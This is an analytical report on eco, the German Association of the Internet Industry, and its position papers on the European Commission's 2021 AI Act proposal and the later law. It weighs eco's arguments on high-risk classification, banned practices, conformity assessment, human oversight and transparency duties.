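# eco's response to the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act

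## Who is eco, and how did it receive the proposal?

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states passed it in 2024 and amended it in 2026. eco, the German Association of the Internet Industry, lobbies for companies that do business on or with the internet. It issued a press statement on the day of the proposal and later a nine-page position paper that goes through the draft article by article. eco supported the draft's general design but wanted changes to nearly every article it discussed.

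### The association

eco has existed since 1995. In eco's *Gestalten Sie mit uns das Internet* (2021), a German-language brochure for prospective members, the association counted more than 1,100 member companies from over 70 countries and described itself as the largest of its kind in Europe. It also owns a piece of the industry it speaks for. eco holds all the shares in DE-CIX Group AG, an operator of internet exchanges, which are sites where internet providers, network operators and content companies pass data directly to one another. The DE-CIX exchange in Frankfurt opened in 1995 and by 2021 carried more than 10 terabits per second at peak times. eco points to this ownership as proof that it knows the business from the inside.

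The association has offices in Cologne, Berlin and Brussels, and it lists AI among its lobbying subjects, alongside data protection, copyright and platform regulation. A working group on law and regulation lets member companies coordinate their lobbying and get involved early in new legislation. In early 2019, eco moved closer to the EU institutions in Brussels. It cultivates contacts there with members of parliament and Commission officials.

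In its entry in the German federal parliament's lobby register, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2022), eco reported spending between 590,001 and 600,000 euros on lobbying in 2021 and named eight employees who lobbied directly. The later version, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists 918 members, down from 1,027 in October 2022, and a larger lobbying budget of between 790,001 and 800,000 euros for 2025. The register covers lobbying of the German parliament and government, so these sums may leave out some of eco's work in Brussels.

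eco's membership matters because eco often argues on behalf of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which in EU usage are firms with fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets. The register gives only the number of members, but eco publishes their names on its web page *Membership Development* (2023), which it last changed in July 2024. The page lists the German subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, as well as Meta Platforms, the American parent company of Facebook. It also lists many small hosting firms, local network operators and one-person consultancies, and a separate association of mid-sized German IT companies. The July 2025 version still includes the same large foreign firms.

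Neither version dates from 2021, so some of these companies may not have belonged to eco when it commented on the AI Act. But both versions make it hard to regard eco as a small-business lobby. A request for less paperwork helps Google as well as a five-person start-up unless eco limits it to SMEs, which it seldom did in August 2021.

### What the Commission proposed

The European Commission took a risk-based approach, with heavier duties for uses of AI that could do more harm. It explained this approach in the memorandum that opens *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2021), the German version of the proposal.

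The Commission proposed banning a few practices because they conflict with EU values. One is social scoring, in which governments rate citizens on their behaviour. The Commission also proposed specific restrictions and safeguards for police use of systems that recognise people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features.

Most of the text concerns high-risk systems, which pose significant risks to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a machine, medical device or toy, or because its use appears in Annex III, a list of areas such as recruitment and credit scoring. The maker of a high-risk system would have to manage its risks, test and document it, and design it so that people can oversee it. Before going on sale, the system would also have to pass a conformity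 assessment, a check that it meets the law's requirements. For machines, medical devices and toys, the Commission made this check part of the procedures manufacturers already follow.

The proposal divides the duties between providers and users. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A user is an organisation that uses the system in its work. If a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants, the company is the provider and the employer who buys it is the user. The 2024 law renamed users "deployers". Most of the duties, and most of eco's complaints, concern providers.

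Some systems outside the high-risk class would face only a duty of transparency. These included chatbots, whose users should know that they are talking to a machine, and deepfakes, which are realistic but artificial images, sound or video. All other systems, such as spam filters, would carry no new duties. National authorities would enforce the rules, and a new European Artificial Intelligence Board would help them work together. The Commission also proposed regulatory sandboxes, in which companies could test new systems under an authority's supervision and guidance.

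The proposal was not yet law in 2021, because the Commission drafts EU legislation but cannot enact it. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, decide on an equal footing, according to the briefing *Artificial intelligence act*, and both can amend the draft. eco addressed its requests to the Commission, so it would need Parliament or the Council to take them up. Parliament provisionally gave the file to its committee on the internal market and consumer protection, with the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei as rapporteur, the member who steers a bill through. Because the AI Act is a regulation, once adopted it would apply directly in every EU country, without needing a national law to put it into effect, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explained in *European Commission: Proposal for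 an Artificial Intelligence Act*.

### May 2020: enforce the laws that exist

eco's first position was a good deal more hostile than its later ones. On 19 February 2020 the Commission had published a White Paper, a discussion document setting out its plans for AI. One half dealt with research and financial support, under the name "ecosystem of excellence", and the other half, the "ecosystem of trust", with regulation. eco's answer came on 18 May, in eco's *Position Paper on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

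eco welcomed much of the first half, including the planned network of universities, the innovation hubs for smaller companies and the partnership with private industry, though it wanted schools and vocational training to benefit too. Its main reservation was that the Commission focused too much on manufacturing and on adding AI to existing businesses, when digital technology tends to disrupt the business models themselves.

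eco called the conclusion that AI needed new rules "not sensible" and advised against "blanket ex-ante regulation", meaning general requirements that a company must satisfy before anything has gone wrong. It argued that the danger of an AI system depends on where somebody uses it. The same application may be harmless alone and critical once a company builds it into a larger system. eco therefore wanted sector-specific rules for particular problems. It thought that adding technical rules for AI to sector rules and general law would multiply standards without helping anyone. Companies already had to obey a large body of law, some of which, like the EU's data protection rules, also binds firms outside Europe. Enforcing that law properly seemed better to eco than adding a special law for AI, which it thought might put digital services at a disadvantage against competitors that don't use AI.

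eco also raised practical objections. If an authority rejected a system trained abroad, the provider might have to retrain it for Europe and prove that the new training data met EU requirements, which small firms could hardly manage. A system that keeps learning would need to be assessed repeatedly. eco asked whether the Commission was demanding more of machines than of people who make comparable decisions. In response to the concern that injured people cannot prove what went wrong inside an AI system, it said the system could be examined in a closed procedure without making its workings public.

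eco's point about context is good, and the Commission's later draft does sort AI largely by use. The claim that existing law would suffice is weaker, because eco did not show which existing law deals with each harm, such as discrimination by an automated system. eco was also unhappy with part of the law it relied on, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It called the GDPR a good basis for AI but blamed it for very difficult conditions in medical AI and complained of its narrow limits on reusing data.

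The Commission heard little support for this position. According to its 2021 memorandum, many interested parties responded to the White Paper consultation, and they largely favoured regulation. The Commission went ahead with a separate law.

### April 2021: a welcome, and 488 billion euros

eco welcomed the draft the day it appeared. Its press statement, *EU AI Package Paves the Way for Innovation* (2021), praised the Commission for refraining from "blanket overregulation" and concentrating on high-risk applications. Oliver Süme, the chair of eco's board, called the proposal an important foundation for using AI with legal security and thought it would make the technology more tangible, particularly for smaller companies.

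Süme asked for strict rules in one field, biometrics, which is the recognition of people by bodily features. He wanted high standards that protect personal rights, with legal barriers strong enough "to avert any sense that AI could be used for mass surveillance", and urged Parliament to hold to this in its deliberations. Few industry bodies ask for firm limits in such a press statement, and eco returned to the subject in later years.

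As examples of high-risk use, eco listed vehicles, agricultural machinery, biometrics and law enforcement. Including vehicles was not quite right because, according to the Commission's memorandum, the AI Act would not apply directly to products such as aircraft and vehicles, which have their own approval systems. Lawmakers would only have to take the Act's requirements into account when they next wrote rules for those sectors.

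In its statement, eco also said that the proposal enables further innovation in a field with a potential of around 488 billion euros for Germany alone by 2025. The figure comes from a study that eco published in 2019 with the consultancy Arthur D. Little (a listed eco member in 2024) and with support from the Vodafone Institute. It corresponds to GDP growth of over 13 per cent between 2019 and 2025, if companies use AI "across the board". About 30 per cent of the sum is additional revenue and about 70 per cent, or roughly 342 billion euros, is cost savings, of which eco assigned 182.5 billion to manufacturing.

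The study appeared two years before the proposal, so it could not assess what the AI Act would do. Estimating the law's effect would require comparing how widely German companies take up AI with it and without it. The figure of 488 billion euros describes a single scenario in which uptake is already complete, so a press statement attacking the draft could just as well have cited it as the sum that regulation puts at risk.

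eco's statement also moves from savings to growth without explaining how, or how fast, one would lead to the other by 2025. When a factory spends less on labour or materials, the economy grows if the freed workers and money produce something else, so the growth need not equal the savings. The number is best read as an upper bound on what AI might have been worth to Germany, and it is not evidence about the regulation.

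### August 2021: the right way forward, with corrections

eco's full response, *Position Paper on the Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (2021), is dated 2 August 2021 and is favourable. eco found that the draft "shows the general right way forward" and accepted that regulation was necessary for people to trust AI, which is more than it had conceded a year earlier. It called the risk-based approach "generally comprehensible" and a proper framework for fair competition. In 2020 it had feared that a purely risk-based approach, applied as broadly as the White Paper suggested, would create enormous obstacles, and had wanted the expected benefits of AI weighed against the risks.

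eco credited the change of tone to the draft itself. The Commission had made clearer which systems the law would cover and how a system comes to count as high-risk, and eco regarded one major criticism as answered. The praise had limits even here, since the same paper asks for a more precise definition of high-risk systems and a narrower Annex III.

In August 2021 eco recalled that in 2020 it had warned against "overly specific rules" and asked for clarity about which systems would fall under which rules. Those points resemble the earlier paper, but they leave out its main one, that AI needed no law of its own. My guess is that eco left this out because by 2021 a law was coming and there was more to gain from improving it than from opposing it.

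 eco itself gave no such reason.

The draft only partly met eco's 2020 objections. It dropped blanket regulation, leaving most AI with no new duties, but it kept ex ante regulation, so providers of high-risk systems would have to meet the requirements before selling them. Much of eco's August paper is about this ex ante regulation. In its conclusion, eco said its main concerns included the draft's failure to say clearly enough what counts as harm to a person, or when an AI system has contributed to it. It also warned that general and abstract terms might lead authorities in different countries to apply the law differently, and that supervision and reporting risked becoming a bureaucracy that would mainly burden smaller companies. With changes on these points, eco thought the AI Act "can become a regulatory success".

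The paper comments on 23 articles and asks for changes to 21 of them. eco welcomes the other two, Article 53 on regulatory sandboxes and Article 55 on help for small providers. Most of its requests are for clearer wording or lighter procedures, but it wants to delete Articles 41 and 51. Article 41 would let the Commission set its own technical requirements where standards are missing or insufficient, and Article 51 would make providers register their high-risk systems.

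## Which uses of AI did eco think were poorly defined?

In August 2021, eco complained that the proposal poorly defined which uses of AI were high-risk and which would be banned. To work out its duties, a company had to know whether its use fell into either category and whether its software counted as AI. eco did not criticise the definition of AI, although three other associations did within the next eight days.

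### What counts as AI

Article 3 of the proposal defined an AI system as software that was developed using at least one technique listed in Annex I and that pursues goals people have set by generating outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The list went well beyond machine learning to include logic-based systems, statistical methods, and search and optimisation.

Bitkom (2021), the association of Germany's IT and telecommunications companies, called the definition "extremely broad" and wanted to strike two entries from the list, "inference and deductive engines" and "statistical approaches". The European industry body DIGITALEUROPE (2021) found it "too wide" because it included fairly basic algorithms, and companies would have to check software that nobody normally calls AI. The KI Bundesverband, a German AI association, and six sister associations from other countries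 warned in the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that "almost any existing and future software" could count as AI. Ireland's government also worried that the definition could capture ordinary automated processes, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a compilation of comments from Hungary, Ireland and France.

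eco's August 2021 paper has no comment on Article 3 or Annex I. The closest it comes is under Article 2, where eco called the law's scope broad and asked for a more precise definition of high-risk systems. Article 2 is an odd place for that request, since it mainly settles which providers and users the law binds. The rules on what is high-risk are in Article 6 and Annex III.

The omission is surprising because a year earlier, in its response to the White Paper, eco had complained that the planned rules would cover practically every algorithm that processes data, and so "most of the software already in use today". Annex I did little to address that complaint. But the Commission now attached most duties to particular uses, so a firm whose statistical software forecasts demand for umbrellas could be an AI provider and have no duties. That may be why eco didn't object to the definition, though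 it gave no reason.

The definition still matters for software in a high-risk area. For example, a program might discard every job application without a driving licence. A person wrote the rule and the program learns nothing, but with logic-based systems on the list, it could count as AI, and then as high-risk AI because it filters applicants. If the law left such programs out, a developer could escape it by getting the same result with a technique that isn't on the list. The European AI Forum asked in the same paragraph for a narrower definition and for duties on any technology with an equivalent effect, but did not explain how to combine the two.

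eco took a position on the definition two years later, after Parliament and the Council had settled their negotiating positions. Parliament wanted to align the definition with the short one used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. eco (2023) welcomed this because it wanted an internationally compatible definition that would not put European providers at a disadvantage. It added that the OECD was revising its text at the time.

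The 2024 law defines AI as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. It has no list of techniques. Its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules people have written, so the driving-licence filter would fall outside the definition. Companies can find separate guidelines on the definition through the European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law.

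### Regulated products and the areas in Annex III

eco asked for a change to each of Article 6's two routes into the high-risk class, regulated products and the uses in Annex III.

For AI in products, eco accepted strict rules where the AI's function was critical to the product but questioned them for everything else, "e.g. in farming applications". It did not say which applications it meant. The proposal already did much of what eco wanted. AI inside a regulated product was high-risk only if the product needed a conformity assessment by an outside body and the AI was a safety component, meaning that it performed a safety function or that its failure would endanger people or property. That definition covers software that stops a harvesting robot when somebody walks in front of it, but not software that estimates the yield. Tractors, like other vehicles, were not directly covered by the Act.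 Some cases are harder to classify. A sprayer that overdoses a field damages property, but it isn't obvious whether that makes its software a safety component.

eco's other request was to specify and narrow the eight areas in Annex III, so as to avoid "legal uncertainty for companies". It called the same areas "clear and understandable" in the same sentence and named none that it would cut. DIGITALEUROPE was more useful to a legislator here. It supported having a detailed list but pointed to the entry on critical infrastructure, which as written could catch office management software. Bitkom wanted to bring back the White Paper's double test, under which both the sector and the use had to involve significant risks. eco had criticised that test in 2020 for setting the bar too low, since the Commission's examples of risky sectors included all of healthcare, energy and transport.

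Other critics thought Annex III was too short. In a joint statement from November 2021, reprinted in Statewatch's *EU*, 115 civil society organisations called for new areas on healthcare and insurance. They also wanted it to be possible to add further areas later, because the proposal only let the Commission add uses within the existing eight. Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI* (2021) agreed with classing AI at work as high-risk but argued that the proposal fell far short of protecting workers adequately.

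In July 2023 eco described its earlier criticism of Annex III as harsher than it had been. It wrote that it had already noted that the uses listed there "are defined too broadly" and that providers faced an unnecessarily high bureaucratic burden as a result. In 2021 eco had complained about bureaucracy in many places, but in its comment on Annex III it asked only for more precision and a narrower scope.

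Parliament had meanwhile lengthened the list, which may explain the sharper tone. Parliament also wanted to treat general-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots, as high-risk if somebody could use it for an Annex III purpose. eco objected that such systems have so many uses that nearly all of them would count as high-risk. It proposed duties only where a provider can reasonably expect a high-risk use and the system poses a high risk to the interests the law protects.

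eco also opposed adding the recommender systems of very large social media platforms, because the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already makes those platforms assess and reduce such risks. The overlap is real, though eco also had members with a direct interest: Meta was on its 2024 membership list. Both objections fared well. The final Annex III does not include social media recommender systems, and general-purpose models got a chapter of their own, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) records.

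### One CV-sorting tool under two texts

A five-person software firm that sells employers a program for sorting CVs would be the provider of a high-risk system. The 2021 version of Annex III covered AI for recruiting or selecting people, and it gave "screening or filtering applications" as an example. The firm's size would make no difference, because the Commission exempted small providers from the entry on credit scoring if they built a system for their own use, but included no such exception for recruitment.

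Even a program that only copies degrees and job titles from CVs into a table counts as AI for recruitment, and Article 6 gave the firm no way to argue that it was harmless.

Article 6(3) of the 2024 law gave it one. A system in an Annex III area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. To qualify, it must do one of the following:

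- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment;
- prepare for an assessment in one of the Annex III areas.

The exemption never covers profiling, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example by predicting how well they will work.

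The European Commission gives recruitment examples on its AI Act website. A system that organises CV information in a searchable internal database for recruiters is exempt. A system that scores candidates against a job description and produces a "top 5" is high-risk, even though the recruiter may overrule it, because the ranking is a primary input to the decision. The high-risk duties therefore apply to the ranking version of the firm's program but not to the simple version.

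The firm might well want to build something in between, such as a CV database with a filter for years of experience. In another example, the Commission classes a tool as high-risk because it searches CV databases using criteria of this kind, entered by a recruiter, and generates a shortlist. The firm would have to guess where searching ends and shortlisting begins. The Commission is also slightly inconsistent, since it exempts the searchable database as a "narrow procedural task" under point (d) of Article 6(3) but puts such tasks under point (a) in its other examples.

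eco had treated breadth and uncertainty as one problem that a narrower list would solve. For recruitment software they turned out to be separate problems. The 2021 entry was broad but fairly easy to apply, while the 2024 exemption spares some harmless tools and makes companies judge whether theirs is one of them.

### Could companies classify their systems?

appliedAI's *Empfehlungen für innovationsfreundliche Klassifizierungsregeln in der KI-Verordnung* (2023) is the best test of eco's claim about legal uncertainty. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, took 106 AI systems from its public library of business applications, covering ten company functions such as purchasing, marketing and human resources. With partner companies, it had turned the Commission's draft and some 2022 amendments into a series of questions about whether a system is AI, whether the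 law applies to it, whether its use is banned and, if not, whether it is high-risk.

| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |
| Possibly banned | 1 | 1% |

The Commission had expected 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems to be high-risk. In this sample, at least 18 per cent were high-risk, and the share would rise to 58 per cent if all the unclear cases were also high-risk.

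Thirty of the unclear cases came under Annex III. Thirteen of those concerned law enforcement, mostly because companies could not tell when they were acting on an authority's behalf, as when a bank looks for money laundering because the law requires it. Another 12 unclear cases came under the rules for regulated products, where the meaning of "safety component" was unclear. In human resources, by contrast, nine of the ten systems were clearly high-risk and only one was unclear.

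eco was right that the boundary was uncertain, but its request to narrow Annex III was too general to help a legislator find the unclear parts. The 40 per cent figure should also be read with caution, because the library is not a random sample of the AI that companies use and leaves out most AI inside products. The companies that helped design the test had an interest in the result. Some cases may have been unclear because of short descriptions in the library rather than because of the law. appliedAI was itself unsure where to draw the line, since it classed one bank's money-laundering detector as clearly high-risk but listed money-laundering checks as a cause of unclear cases.

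By July 2025 eco had stopped asking for a shorter list. In *Targeted Stakeholder Consultation on Classification of AI Systems as High-Risk*, its reply to a Commission questionnaire, eco called Annex III "already very comprehensive", opposed any expansion and thought it too soon to remove anything. It wanted clarity about the exemptions in Article 6(3) because it thought their interpretation would decide whether the law keeps to a risk-based approach or also regulates low-risk systems. eco (2025) repeated this in a German policy briefing on 23 July. The request is much more precise than the one from 2021, and the CV database shows why companies need an answer.

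The Commission should have published guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems by 2 February 2026 (datalawgy, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026). It released a draft only on 19 May (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, 2026). The consultation closed on 23 June, and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December. The guidelines will not be binding, but authorities will probably use them as a benchmark, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). The Digital Omnibus on AI gave companies more time by postponing the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

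The draft guidelines settle one of appliedAI's questions. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that "safety component" has its own meaning in the AI Act, regardless of its meaning in older product laws. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft guidelines "significantly broaden the practical scope" of the high-risk rules, whereas eco wanted them narrowed.

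### Manipulation and psychological harm

eco broadly agreed with the bans in Article 5, but it found the one on manipulation hard to apply. The Commission wanted to ban AI that influences people below the level of awareness, or exploits weaknesses due to age or disability, and materially distorts their behaviour. The ban would apply only if the system did so "in a manner that causes or is likely to cause" physical or psychological harm.

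eco asked how anyone could establish that a person's behaviour had been distorted, and how they could trace the change to the AI system. Establishing psychological harm would take a medical examination. And because the ban also covered harm that was merely likely, a company might face an accusation that was "impossible to disprove", which could put it off using AI at all. eco supported the aim of the ban but wanted clearer wording.

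In this argument, eco confuses actual harm with possible harm. A doctor may have to examine a person to confirm an injury, but the likelihood of harm depends on how a design affects its users in general. An authority can study that, and a company can respond with its own tests. The wording also did not require the company to prove its innocence. eco's criticism that the text was unclear was stronger, since the text did not specify how likely or how serious the harm had to be.

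The civil society organisations wanted to remove the harm condition. In their statement, which Statewatch co-signed, they argued that manipulation undermines a person's autonomy and is therefore harmful in itself. Removing the condition would have avoided the medical question but made the ban much wider.

The 2024 law keeps and tightens the condition. The system must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. This answers eco's question about what distortion means better than the proposal did. The harm must be significant, and if it has not yet happened it must be "reasonably likely". The article no longer mentions "psychological harm", although the preamble still counts serious effects on psychological health as harm. Proof remains difficult, because an authority now has to show what somebody would have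 decided without the AI system.

### Social scoring and biometric surveillance

In 2021 eco called the ban on social scoring by governments balanced and well-considered. In 2023 it feared that the ban might be extended to businesses that assess creditworthiness or sort customers for personalised offers, and asked that it apply only to state actors. The civil society organisations wanted it to cover private companies too. The 2024 law covers them, but bans only scoring that leads to unjustified treatment or to disadvantages in an unrelated context.

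On biometrics, eco moved towards the civil society position. The Commission proposed to ban the police, with exceptions, from identifying people remotely and in real time in public places. In August 2021 eco thought the ban would help people trust AI, and it did not object to the exceptions. It acknowledged that the EU has limited powers over national security. It asked only that the law never oblige private companies to use such systems in their own surveillance, for example at railway stations.

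eco's August paper was milder on biometric identification than some other responses to the proposal. *New AI law proposal calls out harms of biometric mass surveillance* (2021), by the digital rights network EDRi, criticised the Commission for leaving private companies and public authorities other than the police out of its proposed ban, and for allowing the police to identify people afterwards from recordings. The European AI Forum, an industry body, also wanted to ban identification from recordings and to drop the exceptions for particular crimes. eco's paper was also milder than its own press statement in April, which had demanded strong legal barriers against mass surveillance.

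By July 2023 eco was calling for "a complete ban on biometric surveillance in public spaces". It welcomed Parliament's stricter text and criticised the Council's exceptions. As a fallback, eco proposed in the same paper that if the law allowed any biometric recognition in public, it should be only in individual cases and with a judge's approval, and nobody should store the recordings. eco also wanted exceptions for child safety measures and for private uses such as a door lock that recognises its owner's face.

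The 2024 law bans real-time identification by the police but keeps exceptions, including searches for missing people and for suspects in serious crimes. In July 2025 eco asked the Commission to tighten the ban and close "the existing loopholes". It opposed banning more practices, arguing that existing law already covered all relevant risks. Parliament and the Council still added a ban in 2026 on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material.

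## Why did eco call the duties on high-risk AI too heavy?

eco thought the proposal would make providers of high-risk AI spend too much effort on proving that they followed the rules. In August 2021 it called some of the duties bureaucratic and others redundant, and it considered one of them futile. Several of these complaints misread the proposal, which was more lenient than eco suggested. The cost of quality management for small firms was a more serious problem. On this point the Commission's own supporting study helps eco's case more than eco's paper does, since the paper contains no figures.

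### How a provider would check its system

Under Article 43 of the Commission's proposal, the conformity assessment procedure depended on the kind of system. AI in regulated products would go through the existing product checks. For remote biometric identification, the provider could do the assessment itself only if it had fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Harmonised standards are European technical standards, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Common specifications are technical requirements that the Commission sets. A provider that had not fully applied either would need a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to carry out conformity assessments, to examine its quality management and technical documentation under Annex VII.

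In the other seven areas of Annex III, providers assessed themselves under Annex VI. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024) gives the steps as they stand in the 2024 law:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the requirements for high-risk AI.
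3. It verifies that the way it designed and developed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation.

The five-person firm with the CV-sorting tool would use this procedure, because recruitment is one of the seven areas. Most of its work would come before step 1. It would have to analyse the tool's risks, examine the training data for bias, build in automatic logging and write instructions for employers. After step 3 it would sign a declaration of conformity, add the CE marking that shows a product meets EU law, and register the tool. It would have to keep the paperwork for ten years. Nobody outside the firm would need to inspect the tool before employers used it.

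The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, thought self-assessment was too easy. Its August 2021 summary, *KI-Regeln für Fairness und Verbrauchervertrauen*, asked for an independent assessment of every high-risk system, arguing that people would not trust opaque systems that only their makers had checked. But the qualified notified bodies needed to carry out such assessments were "in extremely short supply", according to *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the Commission had ordered from the think tank CEPS and two consultancies. *Article 43* of the 2024 law still provides for both internal control and outside assessment, and most Annex III providers assess themselves.

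### eco's case against the procedure

eco called the procedure too bureaucratic and too difficult for many companies, and warned that it would divert resources from development to checking compliance. It wanted the law to state more abstract requirements and leave providers and notified bodies to develop the procedures.

For most uses listed in Annex III, the draft was already close to this. Annex VI prescribed no particular test, and the provider could choose its own technical solutions. Most of the CV firm's effort would go into meeting the requirements, so a looser Article 43 would have saved it little. eco's complaint about diverted resources is fair, but it applies to the requirements rather than to Article 43.

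eco also said that a lighter procedure would help in fields that are already regulated, such as finance. The Commission had largely provided for this. If a bank built its own credit-scoring system, the conformity assessment would be part of ordinary banking supervision, and the bank's existing governance rules would count as its quality management system. The arrangement covered only licensed credit institutions, so a software company selling a scoring program to banks would have to follow Annex VI like anyone else. But banking supervision does not cover such a company in the same way, so there would be less to duplicate.

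eco had a better argument about systems that keep learning after sale. A provider had to repeat the assessment after any substantial modification, meaning a change that may affect compliance or that alters the system's purpose. eco asked how this could work with machine learning. The proposal partly addressed this by exempting changes that the provider had planned and documented at the first assessment. The CV firm could therefore state in advance that its tool would adjust its rankings each month using recruiters' feedback, and within what limits. If the tool drifted beyond those limits, for example by starting to mark down applicants with career breaks, the firm would need a new assessment. But it might not notice the drift in time, and the proposal included no method for detecting it.

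### Duties that eco thought redundant

eco did not object to everything. It agreed with the duty to run a risk management system (Article 9) and found the article flexible enough, asking only for a clause to keep the effort reasonable.

eco was more critical of Article 10, on data. The Commission wanted training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", and wanted providers to look for biases and gaps. eco considered this redundant because the GDPR and several planned EU laws also covered data. It added that the article would at least have had a purpose if it had settled who is liable for faulty systems.

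The overlap is smaller than eco claimed. The GDPR mainly determines whether and how a company may use personal data. A CV firm could comply with it fully and still train its tool on the files of past employees who were nearly all men. Article 10 addressed that problem. It also let providers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In its *Position Paper on the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2026), dated 2 March, eco wanted this permission extended to all AI systems, because developers often cannot measure bias without such data. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier view that the article was redundant.

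A better objection to Article 10, which eco didn't raise, was that no large dataset is free of errors. The 2024 law requires error-free and complete data only "to the best extent possible".

Article 17 required a quality management system, with written policies and procedures for design, testing, data, record-keeping and staff responsibilities. eco argued that the conformity assessment and the other duties already covered this. Article 17 does repeat some of those duties, including the risk management system and incident reporting. But self-assessment depends on Article 17, because the first step under Annex VI is to check the quality management system. Without one, a firm would have little to show that it tests each new version as carefully as the first. eco was right that the promise to keep the duty "proportionate to the size" of the provider was vague.

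By 2026 eco had a clearer example of duplication. The 2024 law requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, while the GDPR may require a data protection impact assessment of the same system. The law allows the two assessments to be coordinated, but eco feared that each country would do this differently. It wanted providers to decide whether one assessment was enough, even though the duty falls on deployers.

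### Logs, overrides and instructions

eco found the record-keeping rules in Article 12 too detailed and singled out point 4. That point requires logs of when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. It applies only to remote biometric identification, a field in which eco itself had called for high standards in April 2021. The CV tool would need only automatic logs that make its operation traceable to a degree appropriate to its purpose.

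eco criticized the rules on human oversight (Article 14) more strongly, saying they went "far beyond reasonable requirements". It pointed to the power to override a system's output or stop the system, and asked when such drastic interventions would be justified. It also wanted room for "larger-scale automated decision-making".

The article set out what the person overseeing the system must be able to do. A recruiter, for example, had to be able to disregard the tool's ranking, but did not have to reject it or review every candidate by hand. Only biometric identification had a fixed procedure, which required two people to confirm a match before anyone acted on it. eco's question about when to intervene is also fairly easy to answer. The employer decides, as it would with advice from a junior colleague. The requirement that overseers "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations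 was less realistic, and the 2024 law instead requires them to properly understand the relevant ones.

Human oversight conflicts with scale. A recruiter who supervises 10,000 rankings a day has little practical power to override them, and hiring more recruiters reduces the savings from automation. eco favoured scale, but did not say how an applicant wrongly rejected by the tool would get a person to review the decision.

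eco's complaint about users concerned the duty to follow the provider's instructions, which it located in Article 29(4), although the duty is in Article 29(1). It feared that this would stop companies from testing new uses or adapting a system to their needs. Article 28 let them do both, at a price. An employer that substantially modified the CV tool, or changed its intended purpose, would become its provider and take over the provider's duties, while the original firm would no longer count as the provider. Somebody has to answer for the altered system, and the company that altered it knows best what it did. eco had more of a point about small adjustments that depart from the instructions without being substantial. Article 29 forbade them and Article 28 offered no way around this.

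### Who should write the technical requirements?

The requirements for high-risk AI were general. For example, they required an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number. Article 40 left the details to harmonised standards, which industry experts largely write. Article 41 let the Commission adopt common specifications where standards were missing or insufficient, or where it saw a need to address particular safety or fundamental rights concerns.

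eco asked for the article on official specifications to be deleted. It warned of "state-governed" AI systems and argued that industry had shown it could produce standards itself, and that official specifications might thwart this work. The warning about state-governed systems was exaggerated, because a provider could depart from the specifications if it justified its own solution as at least equivalent. But the Commission would have had wide discretion to judge a standard insufficient. The 2024 law narrowed that discretion. The Commission must generally request a standard first, and may issue its own specifications if, for instance, nobody delivers one on time.

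eco also claimed that deleting the article would leave the protection of fundamental rights unaltered. The requirements would indeed have stayed the same, but the procedure would have become harder for some companies. A provider of biometric identification could assess itself only by using harmonised standards or common specifications. Without Article 41, any delay in the standards would have forced it to hire a notified body.

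### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

The transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes in Article 52 applied whether or not a system was high-risk. eco thought the chatbot rule was pointless because well-meaning companies already tell people they are dealing with a chatbot, and ill-willed ones won't. It considered the duty to label content worse, because labelling could harm artistic and press freedom.

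The futility argument would count against most laws. It also leaves out companies that are neither generous nor malicious, and that would disclose a chatbot only if their competitors had to. The duty fell on the chatbot's provider, so a shop that bought one would get the notice built in, even if its owner never thought about it. A rule also gives an authority grounds to act against those who ignore it. eco's alternative, an exemption for companies acting in good faith, would have made the authority argue about a company's motives before it could act.

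The article already contained exceptions for much of what worried eco. It required no notice where the use of AI was obvious from the context, and its deepfake rule did not apply where the use was necessary for freedom of expression or of the arts, subject to safeguards. Editors might still be unsure which uses counted as "necessary".

vzbv wanted to go much further than Article 52. It asked that providers and professional users of high-risk systems explain an individual result on request, including the data and criteria behind it, because people can challenge unfair treatment only if they can understand the decision. A rejected applicant learns very little from a notice saying that AI was involved.

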